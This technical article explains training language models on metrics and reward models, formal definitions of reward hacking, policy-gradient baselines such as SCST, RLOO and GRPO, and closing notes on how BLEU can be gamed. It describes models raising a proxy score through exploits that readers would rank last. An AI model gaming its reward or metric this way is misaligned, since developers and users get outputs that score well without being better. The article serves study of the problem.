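# Training language models directly on a metric: how the metric is gamed, how to detect it, and what reduces it

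## Training a language model on a score

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an output's tokens gives the probability of the whole output, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs for each input. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards, such a distribution is called a policy.

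Developers usually train a language model to predict human-written text. They can also train it on a score. The model produces complete outputs, something outside the model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. In the mid-2010s, the scores came from automatic metrics for machine translation and summarisation. Today they often come from models of human preference, other language models or software tests. The score only approximates the quality the developer wants, and training often produces outputs that score higher without being better.

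### The two objectives

Maximum-likelihood training needs pairs of an input $x$, say a German sentence, and a reference $y$, a human-written output for that input. For a reference of $T$ tokens the loss is

$$L_{\text{ML}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. At each position the network receives the input and the true preceding tokens of the reference, and the loss falls as it puts more probability on the true next token. Practitioners call this teacher forcing. It is cheap, and it gives a training signal at every token.

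Sequence-level training drops the token-by-token target. It maximises the expected score of a complete output,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x, y) \right],$$

averaged over the inputs in the training set. Here $y$ is an output that the policy itself has produced and $r(x,y)$ is its score. A reference may still play a part, but only inside the scoring function. Suppose that for some input the policy produces output A with probability 0.7 and output B with probability 0.3, and that A scores 20 and B scores 40. The expected score is 26. Moving a tenth of the total probability from A to B raises it to 28, and nothing in the calculation depends on why B scores higher.

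Nobody can compute this average exactly for real text, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ possible twenty-word outputs. Training instead uses an estimate called the policy gradient, computed from a sample of outputs.

### Why train on whole outputs

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons for moving from maximum-likelihood training to training on a score. One is exposure bias. During maximum-likelihood training, the network always continues a correct prefix, but in use it continues a prefix it generated itself, which may contain a mistake. Because the training data held no prefixes with such mistakes, one error can lead to another.

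Researchers disagree about how much damage exposure bias does. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text, had it continue either real passages or passages it had written itself, and compared the quality of the continuations. If errors accumulate, the real passages should lead to much better continuations, and the advantage should grow with the length of the passage. Measured by BLEU, a metric of word overlap, the ratio between the two conditions stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for passages of 20 to 60 tokens, with no upward trend. Shuffling the words of the real passages did more harm (ratios of 1.06 to 1.10), but the model still recovered and wrote passable text. Human evaluation also pointed to a limited loss. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) concluded instead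 that errors do accumulate and degrade the text, and that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts held-out text, does not capture this accumulation.

Current models write far longer outputs than the ones He and colleagues studied, which gives errors more room to build up. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied small reasoning models trained on the worked solutions of larger ones. It compared the small model's next-token probabilities after its own partial solutions with its probabilities after the larger model's partial solutions, and found that the difference grew as the solutions got longer. This suggests that errors build up but doesn't measure them directly, since even a flawless model would predict different tokens after different texts.

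Exposure bias is a weaker argument for training on a metric than it first appears, however large the bias is, because a developer can change the source of the prefixes without using a metric. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) lists sequence-level training as one remedy among several. Another is scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own words into the prefixes during maximum-likelihood training. Its targets still follow the word positions of the reference, even when the model's text has diverged from it. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", but the target for the next word is still "walk". On-policy distillation avoids this problem because a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token of the text that the weaker model wrote. Both remedies expose the model to its own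 mistakes without needing an external score.

The case for training on a score rests on the mismatch between the training loss and the test metric. Maximum-likelihood training teaches a model to predict one word at a time, while developers judge the finished system by a metric computed on whole outputs. Metrics such as BLEU are not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot optimise them directly. The policy gradient can, because it needs only the score of each sampled output. Ranzato and colleagues trained models first with maximum likelihood and then with the policy gradient, and these beat the likelihood-trained baselines on summarisation, translation and image captioning. Because the training scores, BLEU and ROUGE-2, were also the test metrics, the results show that the method raises the metric, but not whether readers would prefer the outputs.

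### What supplies the score

The oldest external scores are word-overlap metrics, which count words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference. BLEU measures the share of the output's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2 instead measures the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in the output.

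A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings. BLEURT and COMET, for example, can both give credit to a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. Quality estimation scores a translation from the source text alone, so a developer can train on inputs that nobody has translated. A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade an output or choose the better of two, often against a written list of criteria. Tests and verifiers check a definite result, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one.

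### The proxy and the intended quality

One of these scores becomes a proxy when training optimises it in place of the quality the developer wants. That quality usually has no formula, so developers estimate it by careful human judgement or, where one exists, by a known correct answer. For example, a human reader would accept the output "Negotiations finished with no agreement" as equivalent to the reference "The talks ended without a deal", but a metric that counts exact word matches would count none.

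Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, write $r^*(x,y)$ for the intended quality and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy, and define the proxy gap as

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

The subtraction only makes sense when both quantities are on a common scale, so a BLEU score and a human rating must be converted first. A proxy that overrates every output by the same amount, however large, still ranks them correctly and does no harm in training. A gap that varies between outputs does harm, because training then moves probability towards the outputs that the proxy overrates most.

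Verifiers also leave a gap between the score and what the developer wants, though a narrower one. A check on the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a fabricated one that happens to end in the right number. This matters only if the developer wants a valid derivation as well as the right number.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means raising the proxy without raising the intended quality, or while lowering it. Two formal definitions are more precise, and the same training run can count as reward hacking under one but not the other. Here, $\tilde J(\pi)$ is the expected proxy score of a policy $\pi$, and $J^*(\pi)$ is its expected intended quality.

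Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of the two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended quality. The definition is symmetric in the two rewards and doesn't depend on a training run or a starting point.

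Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, bring in a starting point, the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which for a language model is usually the model before training on the score. They first require the proxy to be a reasonable one: across outputs drawn from the base policy, $\tilde r$ and $r^*$ must have a positive correlation. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy ends up below the base policy,

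$$J^*(\pi) < J^*(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

A small example shows the difference between the two. Suppose a summariser can produce three summaries of an article: a vague one (proxy 0.2, intended quality 0.2), an accurate one (proxy 0.6, intended quality 0.9), and one stuffed with phrases likely to occur in the reference (proxy 0.9, intended quality 0.7). The base policy writes the vague and accurate summaries equally often and never writes the stuffed one. Policy P always writes the accurate summary, and policy Q always writes the stuffed one.

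| Policy | Expected proxy | Expected intended quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| P | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Going from P to Q raises the proxy from 0.60 to 0.90 and lowers the intended quality from 0.90 to 0.70, so the pair of rewards is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The other definition applies to this proxy because, on the base policy's outputs, the better summary also scores higher. Fully optimising the proxy leads to Q, but Q's intended quality of 0.70 is still above the base policy's 0.55, so no reward hacking has occurred under this definition. If the stuffed summary had an intended quality of only 0.4, the example would have met both definitions.

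The base-policy definition is lenient, because a run that reaches P and then continues to Q loses more than half of its real gain and still passes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a stricter test, which counts a proxy as misspecified if its best policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward. Q fails this test when compared with P.

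The definitions also differ on scores that have no positive relation to the goal. If a developer mistakenly trained on the negative of the intended quality, one definition would count the score and the quality as a hackable pair, because every improvement in one is a loss in the other. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately exclude this case because they don't consider such a score a proxy, and they treat its failure as a design error.

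Hackability is nearly unavoidable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies is rich enough, for instance all policies that give every action some probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. No practical metric meets the first condition, and a metric that meets the second is useless. However, a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, so optimising a hackable proxy doesn't have to make matters worse. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but some accounts, including the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, describe the definition as if optimisation had to do harm.

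Training a language model on a score can make it worse than it was before training. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model, a network that scores responses, and used a larger reward model as the stand-in for true quality. The language model's score on the larger reward model fell from 16.37 before training to 9.16 after training without any constraint on the policy. They did not train on the larger reward model for comparison because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

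The problem also occurs with ordinary scores. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with one reward for correct mathematics answers and another for responses under 200 tokens. After training on correctness alone, the model solved one problem in 205 tokens, but after training on both rewards, it responded to the same problem with only a wrong answer, eight tokens long.

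### Reward models are metrics too

The reward models in these experiments come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a network $r$ so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The policy then trains on $r$. A learned metric such as BLEURT has much the same make-up: text goes in, a number comes out, and human judgements supply the training data. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two are close to being one technology with two literatures. In his count, citations from one field to the other make up less than a tenth of the total.

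Gehrmann supports this with a small test in which a metric did a reward model's job, in some cases better than a much larger general model. He ran COMETKiwi, a 2022 quality-estimation metric with 550 million parameters, on a set of hard translation pairs from a benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick the translation that human raters scored higher. On translations into Chinese, COMETKiwi chose correctly 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, the larger model. On translations into English it did clearly worse, with 59% against GPT-4o's 71% from German and 77% from Chinese.

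Reward models and model judges also share faults. Both tend to favour longer answers, a confident tone and polished style, because these features went together with human approval in the training data. They learned from people, but those people judged only outputs from earlier policies. Training on the score moves the new policy towards different kinds of output, where nobody has checked the score against human opinion. BLEU has the same weakness for a simpler reason. Its designers meant it for comparing genuine attempts at translation, and a policy trained on it need not make one.

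A metric still usually covers one task and one aspect of quality, while a reward model has to score almost anything a user might ask for, including whether a refusal was appropriate, and its standards depend on the company that built it. Gehrmann therefore wants the two fields to share methods but keep metrics and reward models separate. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. This applies when a developer trains on a metric and then reports the same metric as proof of progress.

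## Policy gradients and baselines, step by step

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise the expected score. Ronald Williams published its basic estimator, REINFORCE, in 1992. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by that output's score. Later methods differ mainly in what they subtract from the score before multiplying.

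### The REINFORCE estimator

For one input $x$, the expected score is a sum over all possible outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The score of a given output doesn't depend on the parameters $\theta$, so only the probabilities change when $\theta$ changes:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This sum still runs over every possible output. The chain rule gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, or $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs:

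$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

The algorithm can now sample one output $y$, score it, and use

$$g = r(x,y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

as its estimate. The formula contains no derivative of $r$, which is why the metric need not be differentiable.

Maximum-likelihood training uses the same sum over tokens, but the tokens come from the reference. REINFORCE in effect treats the model's own output as a reference, and the score determines how strongly the model learns to imitate it. Every token gets the same multiplier, whether or not it affected the score.

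The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Take again a policy that produces output A, which scores 20, with probability 0.7, and output B, which scores 40, with probability 0.3. Let a single parameter set B's probability through the logistic function. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.7 for B and −0.3 for A, so a sample of B gives the estimate $40 \times 0.7 = 28$ and a sample of A gives $20 \times (-0.3) = -6$. The average, $0.3 \times 28 - 0.7 \times 6 = 4.2$, is the true gradient. But on average seven samples in ten are A, and updating on any of them makes A more probable, even though it is the worse output, because its score is positive. The standard deviation of the estimate is 15.6, almost four times the true gradient.

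### Why a baseline is safe

The usual remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the score:

$$g = \big(r(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The difference $r - b$ is the advantage. An output that scores above the baseline becomes more probable, and one that scores below it becomes less probable. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the short proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The subtracted term contributes, on average,

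$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero.

The proof takes $b$ outside the sum, which requires $b$ to be the same for every output the policy could sample. The baseline may therefore depend on the input, the current parameters, or the scores of other outputs sampled independently, but not on the sampled output itself. Setting $b = r(x,y)$, for instance, would make every update zero. The same argument works one token at a time, so a baseline for position $t$ may also depend on the tokens before $t$.

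In the two-output example, the expected score is 26. With $b = 26$, a sample of A gives $(20 - 26) \times (-0.3) = 1.8$ and a sample of B gives $(40 - 26) \times 0.7 = 9.8$. The average is still 4.2, but both estimates now have the right sign and the standard deviation drops from 15.6 to 3.7.

The expected score is a good baseline but not the best one. With $b = 34$, both samples give exactly 4.2 and the noise disappears. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shrinking the Variance* that the variance-minimising baseline depends on the squared size of $\nabla \log \pi$ for each output, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. Practitioners therefore use an estimate of the expected score instead, and most of the baselines below are ways to estimate it.

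### Learned predictors

The estimate that takes the least compute is a moving average of all scores so far. It doesn't depend on the input, so when an input is hard and every output scores below the average, training makes every sampled output less probable, including the best.

A learned predictor avoids this by estimating the expected score separately for each input or partial output. Ranzato and colleagues used one in MIXER, their method for moving from maximum likelihood to the policy gradient. MIXER at first applies the score only to the last few words of each output and trains the earlier words with maximum likelihood, then gradually lengthens the scored part.

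Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training on human feedback, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from each partial output. If PPO used these predictions only as a baseline, they would not change the expected gradient. However, it usually also replaces part of the actual score with them. This reduces noise further, but the critic's errors can then bias the gradient.

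Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether this trade is worthwhile for language models. PPO's $\lambda$ setting controls how much it relies on the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ it uses the actual score, with the critic only as a baseline, and at $\lambda = 0$ it relies on the critic most. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They argue that a pretrained model's gradient estimates are less noisy than those of a network that starts from random parameters, because the pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. Many earlier reports that REINFORCE fails on text came from models with a weak starting point. The reward in this comparison was the training score, so the result shows which setting optimises the proxy best.

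The critic also takes a lot of memory. PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a fixed reference model for the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model. This memory use explains much of the interest in baselines that need no extra network.

### The model's own greedy output

Self-critical sequence training (SCST), the method of Rennie and colleagues, takes its baseline from the policy itself. For each image, the captioning model samples one caption $y$ at random and generates another, $\hat y$, by greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable word at every step. The metric scores both, and the advantage is $r(x,y) - r(x,\hat y)$. The only extra computation is one more pass through the model.

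Rennie and colleagues tested it on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each, and trained on CIDEr, a word-overlap metric for captions that gives more weight to rarer phrases. The other columns report other automatic metrics that also compare the model's caption with the human ones. The models decoded greedily except in the row marked "beam search", where the decoder keeps several partial captions as it goes and picks the most probable one at the end.

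| Training | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Maximum likelihood, beam search | 94.0 | 25.2 | 52.6 | 29.6 |
| MIXER without a baseline | 101.9 | 24.9 | 53.8 | 30.9 |
| MIXER | 104.9 | 25.4 | 54.3 | 31.7 |
| SCST | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 |

With greedy decoding, MIXER without a baseline gained 11.0 CIDEr points over maximum likelihood. Adding a learned baseline raised the gain to 14.0, and SCST raised it to 15.4. In a later comparison on a stronger model with four random seeds, REINFORCE reached 110.4 without a baseline and 113.2 with a learned one, while SCST reached 113.8. Judged by these scores, which involve no human readers, the choice between the two baselines therefore mattered much less than having one.

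Rennie and colleagues prove that SCST's greedy baseline gives the same expected gradient as any other valid baseline, because the greedy score doesn't depend on the sampled caption. They also argue that SCST ties training to the way the system runs in use, since a sampled caption gains probability only if it beats the current greedy one. But SCST still optimises the average score of the policy's samples, so any advantage over other baselines has to come from less noise. They did measure lower gradient variance than with the learned baseline, except in the first epoch, when most sampled captions scored well below the greedy one. Computing a separate greedy baseline at each word, to credit individual words more precisely, brought no significant gain.

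They also trained a separate model on each of the four metrics, and each metric was highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr improved all four metrics. Training on METEOR raised METEOR to 25.9, only 0.4 higher than training on CIDEr did, and the other three scores fell below those of the maximum-likelihood model, with CIDEr dropping from 90.9 to 80.5. Training on several metrics together did no better overall than training on CIDEr alone.

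### The mean of the other samples

If the policy samples several outputs for the same input, each can serve as part of the baseline for the rest. With $G$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_G$ and scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the leave-one-out baseline for output $i$ is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

The policy samples the outputs independently, so $b_i$ doesn't depend on $y_i$ and the proof applies. This baseline also estimates the expected score directly, whereas the score of a greedy output can be well above or below it.

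In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) replaced the greedy baseline in SCST with the average score of the other samples. Both versions sampled five captions per image. CIDEr rose on all four architectures he tried, from 104.5 to 105.3 on the weakest and from 126.6 to 129.6 on a transformer, and the gradient variance was lower throughout. With longer training on one of the other architectures, the average gain over five runs was 0.6. But when Luo used only one other sample as the baseline, CIDEr was 122.1, slightly below the 122.7 of the greedy baseline, because one score is a noisy estimate of an average.

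Ahmadian and colleagues applied the same estimator to training on human feedback, under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). They treat the whole response as a single action because the reward model scores only complete responses. RLOO beat PPO on all the datasets and models they tested. A simpler policy gradient also beat PPO, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

Many implementations subtract the mean $\mu$ of the whole group, including the output's own score. This breaks the independence that the proof requires, but the damage is only a constant factor. The scores add up to $G\mu$ and also to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, and therefore

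$$r_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

With four outputs, every advantage is three quarters of its leave-one-out value. This shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates.

Small groups still leave the baseline noisy. Training runs for reasoning models often sample 16 or fewer outputs per prompt because generation is expensive. Zeng and colleagues therefore mix two averages:

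$$b_i = (1-\lambda)\,(\text{mean of the prompt's other outputs}) + \lambda\,(\text{mean over the other prompts}).$$

The weight $\lambda$, which is unrelated to PPO's $\lambda$, grows when the prompt's own average is noisy and shrinks when prompts differ greatly in difficulty. The gradient stays unbiased because both averages and the weight exclude the output being scored. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems with four outputs per prompt, this baseline outperformed RLOO.

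### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 and which became a standard method for training reasoning models, also starts from the group mean. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \mu)^2}.$$

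GRPO assigns the advantage $\hat A_i$ to every token of output $i$. It also uses PPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and usually adds a KL penalty.

Subtracting the mean is harmless, but dividing by $\sigma$ changes what training optimises. For a single group, the division only rescales the update. But training adds up updates from many prompts, each with its own $\sigma$, so the division changes the direction of the total. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a question-level difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. With right-or-wrong scores, $\sigma$ is smallest when nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong, so the division gives those prompts extra weight.

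Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the effect for scores of 0 or 1. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ outputs are right. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the right outputs and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. Then

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad g_{\text{undivided}} = \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

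In a group of eight outputs, $\sigma$ is 0.33 if one is right and 0.5 if four are. If $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is the same in both cases, the update from the group with one right output is 66% as long as the other group's under GRPO, and 44% as long without the division by $\sigma$.

Over many large groups, the undivided update raises the success probability $p$, while GRPO raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.05$. A one-point improvement on a prompt the policy solves 5% of the time therefore counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on a prompt it solves half the time. With groups of eight, by Bay and Yearick's exact formula, the ratio is only about 1.3, because most groups for the hard prompt contain no right answer, and a group whose scores are all equal gives no update. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems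 with measured success rates, they put the share of groups that give no update at 44% for groups of eight.

A developer may want extra weight on hard prompts, but that is a choice of objective, not a way to reduce noise. With graded scores such as CIDEr or BLEU, $\sigma$ also varies between groups sampled for the same prompt. It is large when a group happens to contain an outlier, so dividing by $\sigma$ shrinks that group's updates relative to the others.

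GRPO also departs from the policy gradient by dividing each output's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, one with 100 tokens gets a weight of −0.01 per token, and one with 1,000 tokens gets only −0.001. Long wrong answers therefore lose less probability than short ones, and short right answers gain more than long ones.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In their runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Liu and colleagues also found the length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, even though PPO's formula does not contain it. Growing response length may therefore come from how the code averages the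 loss rather than from better reasoning.

Dividing by the standard deviation seems to have little effect on final accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants of GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model over 80 steps of training on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 on two seeds, against 0.526 for the standard version on one seed, a difference no larger than the spread between seeds. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reported a larger gain, with the main measure rising by 0.06 on average across tasks when the division was dropped. Zeng and colleagues, citing other recent work, conclude that developers can leave the division out. The evidence supports them, at least for right-or-wrong scores, because the division changes the objective and nobody has shown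 that it reliably helps.

### Minimum risk training

Machine translation researchers arrived at a similar comparison between outputs by another route. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sample a set $S$ of candidate translations and renormalise their probabilities so that they add up to one within the set:

$$Q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

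They then minimise the expected loss under $Q$. With BLEU as the score and its negative as the loss, this is the same as maximising $\sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, r(x,y)$. Because $Q$ is renormalised, doubling the probability of every candidate leaves it unchanged, so the objective improves only when probability moves from worse candidates to better ones.

The gradient of this objective rearranges into a familiar form:

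$$g = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \bar r = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, r(x,y).$$

The weighted mean score of the candidates acts as a built-in baseline, but the resulting gradient is not an estimate of the ordinary policy gradient. Shen and colleagues drew 100 candidates per sentence, removed duplicates, so that a frequent output counted only once, and added the human reference to the set. They also set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which nearly removes the effect of the policy's probabilities on the weights. A candidate $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as probable as another gets only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, times its weight.

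Minimum risk training raised BLEU from 29.02 to 30.63 on English–French translation and by 5.0 to 6.9 points on five Chinese–English test sets, compared with maximum-likelihood training of the same network. BLEU was again both the training score and the test score, but Shen and colleagues show one translation that visibly improved. The maximum-likelihood model had written "chinese" twice and dropped the phrase "two senate", and the minimum-risk model corrected both errors.

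### What has replaced SCST

By 2020, according to Luo, SCST had become the standard way to train captioning models, and other researchers had applied it to summarisation, reading comprehension and speech recognition. Methods that compare several samples have since replaced it.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) trained the same captioning model with SCST and with GRPO. CIDEr on MSCOCO was 84.3 after maximum likelihood training, 97.6 after SCST and 100.0 after GRPO. On Flickr8k, a much smaller dataset, SCST raised CIDEr from 34.2 to 36.6 but lowered METEOR from 17.2 to 16.4, while GRPO raised both, to 38.3 and 17.5. Liang also reports that SCST runs occasionally collapsed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because GRPO also used five samples instead of one, limited the size of each update and added a KL penalty.

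ReMax, a method for training large language models on human feedback, still uses the greedy baseline. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it alongside RLOO. GRPO, RLOO and their variants are now more common. GRPO and RLOO are similar. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they differ in practice mainly in how they apply the KL penalty and whether they clip the updates. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$.

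### One exploit under each baseline

Suppose a policy samples four outputs for one input, with scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.75. The greedy output scores 0.40. The first three samples are genuine attempts at the task. The fourth is an exploit that scores well because of a weakness in the metric, though a reader would rank it last.

The exploit's advantage with the greedy baseline is $0.75 - 0.40 = 0.35$. The other three outputs average 0.35, so its leave-one-out advantage is $0.75 - 0.35 = 0.40$. GRPO subtracts the group mean of 0.45 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.177, which gives $(0.75 - 0.45)/0.177 = 1.70$.

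| Output | Score | Greedy baseline (SCST) | Mean of the others (RLOO) | Group mean (Dr. GRPO) | Group mean and division (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| 4 (exploit) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.70 |

Every method reinforces the exploit most, because subtracting the same number from every score and dividing by a positive number doesn't change their order. The leave-one-out advantages also keep this order, since they are a positive multiple of the group-mean ones. The larger numbers in the GRPO column don't by themselves mean stronger hacking, because the learning rate sets the overall scale of the updates.

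The exploit also lowers the advantages of the honest outputs. Without it, output 3 would be the best of three and have a leave-one-out advantage of $0.40 - 0.325 = 0.075$. With the exploit in the group, output 3's advantage is −0.07, so training makes the best honest output less probable. The greedy baseline avoids this at first because it doesn't depend on the other samples. But once the exploit becomes the policy's greedy output, the baseline rises to 0.75 and the honest outputs get advantages of −0.45, −0.40 and −0.35.

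In a group of $G$ outputs, GRPO limits each output's advantage to at most $\sqrt{G-1}$. The limit is 1.73 for four outputs, so an exploit with a score of 7.5 would have hardly more advantage than this one. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences. Four outputs with scores of 0.400, 0.401, 0.402 and 0.409 would receive exactly the GRPO advantages in the table, even if the differences between them were only noise in the metric.

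Minimum risk training differs slightly because it adds the reference to the candidates. If the reference scores 1.00 and all five candidates have about equal weight, the mean score is 0.56. The reference then gets the largest push, 0.44. The exploit gets 0.19 and is still the only one of the policy's own outputs to gain.

A baseline can therefore affect hacking only indirectly, through the speed and stability of training. None of these methods can reinforce an exploit until the policy produces it, but training samples many outputs. If the policy writes an exploit once in a thousand outputs, the exploit will appear in about 0.4% of groups of four, or roughly 40 of every 10,000 groups, and each time the update makes it more probable.

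## How word-overlap metrics are gamed

Text that contains phrases from the reference scores well on a word-overlap metric whether or not it makes sense. Most ways to exploit BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr follow from their formulas.

### BLEU

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the precision $p_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

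$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. Repeating a word does little to raise the score, because an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference.

BLEU checks word order only within windows of four words. If a policy cuts the reference into pieces and joins them in the wrong order, each join removes at most one two-word match, two three-word matches and three four-word matches. A long output with few joins therefore loses only a small share of its matches.

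BLEU's brevity penalty depends only on length, so an output that covers half the reference and fills the remaining length with other words avoids the penalty, although the filler lowers its precision. BLEU also gives every n-gram the same weight, so a wrong name or a missing "not" lowers the score no more than a wrong article.

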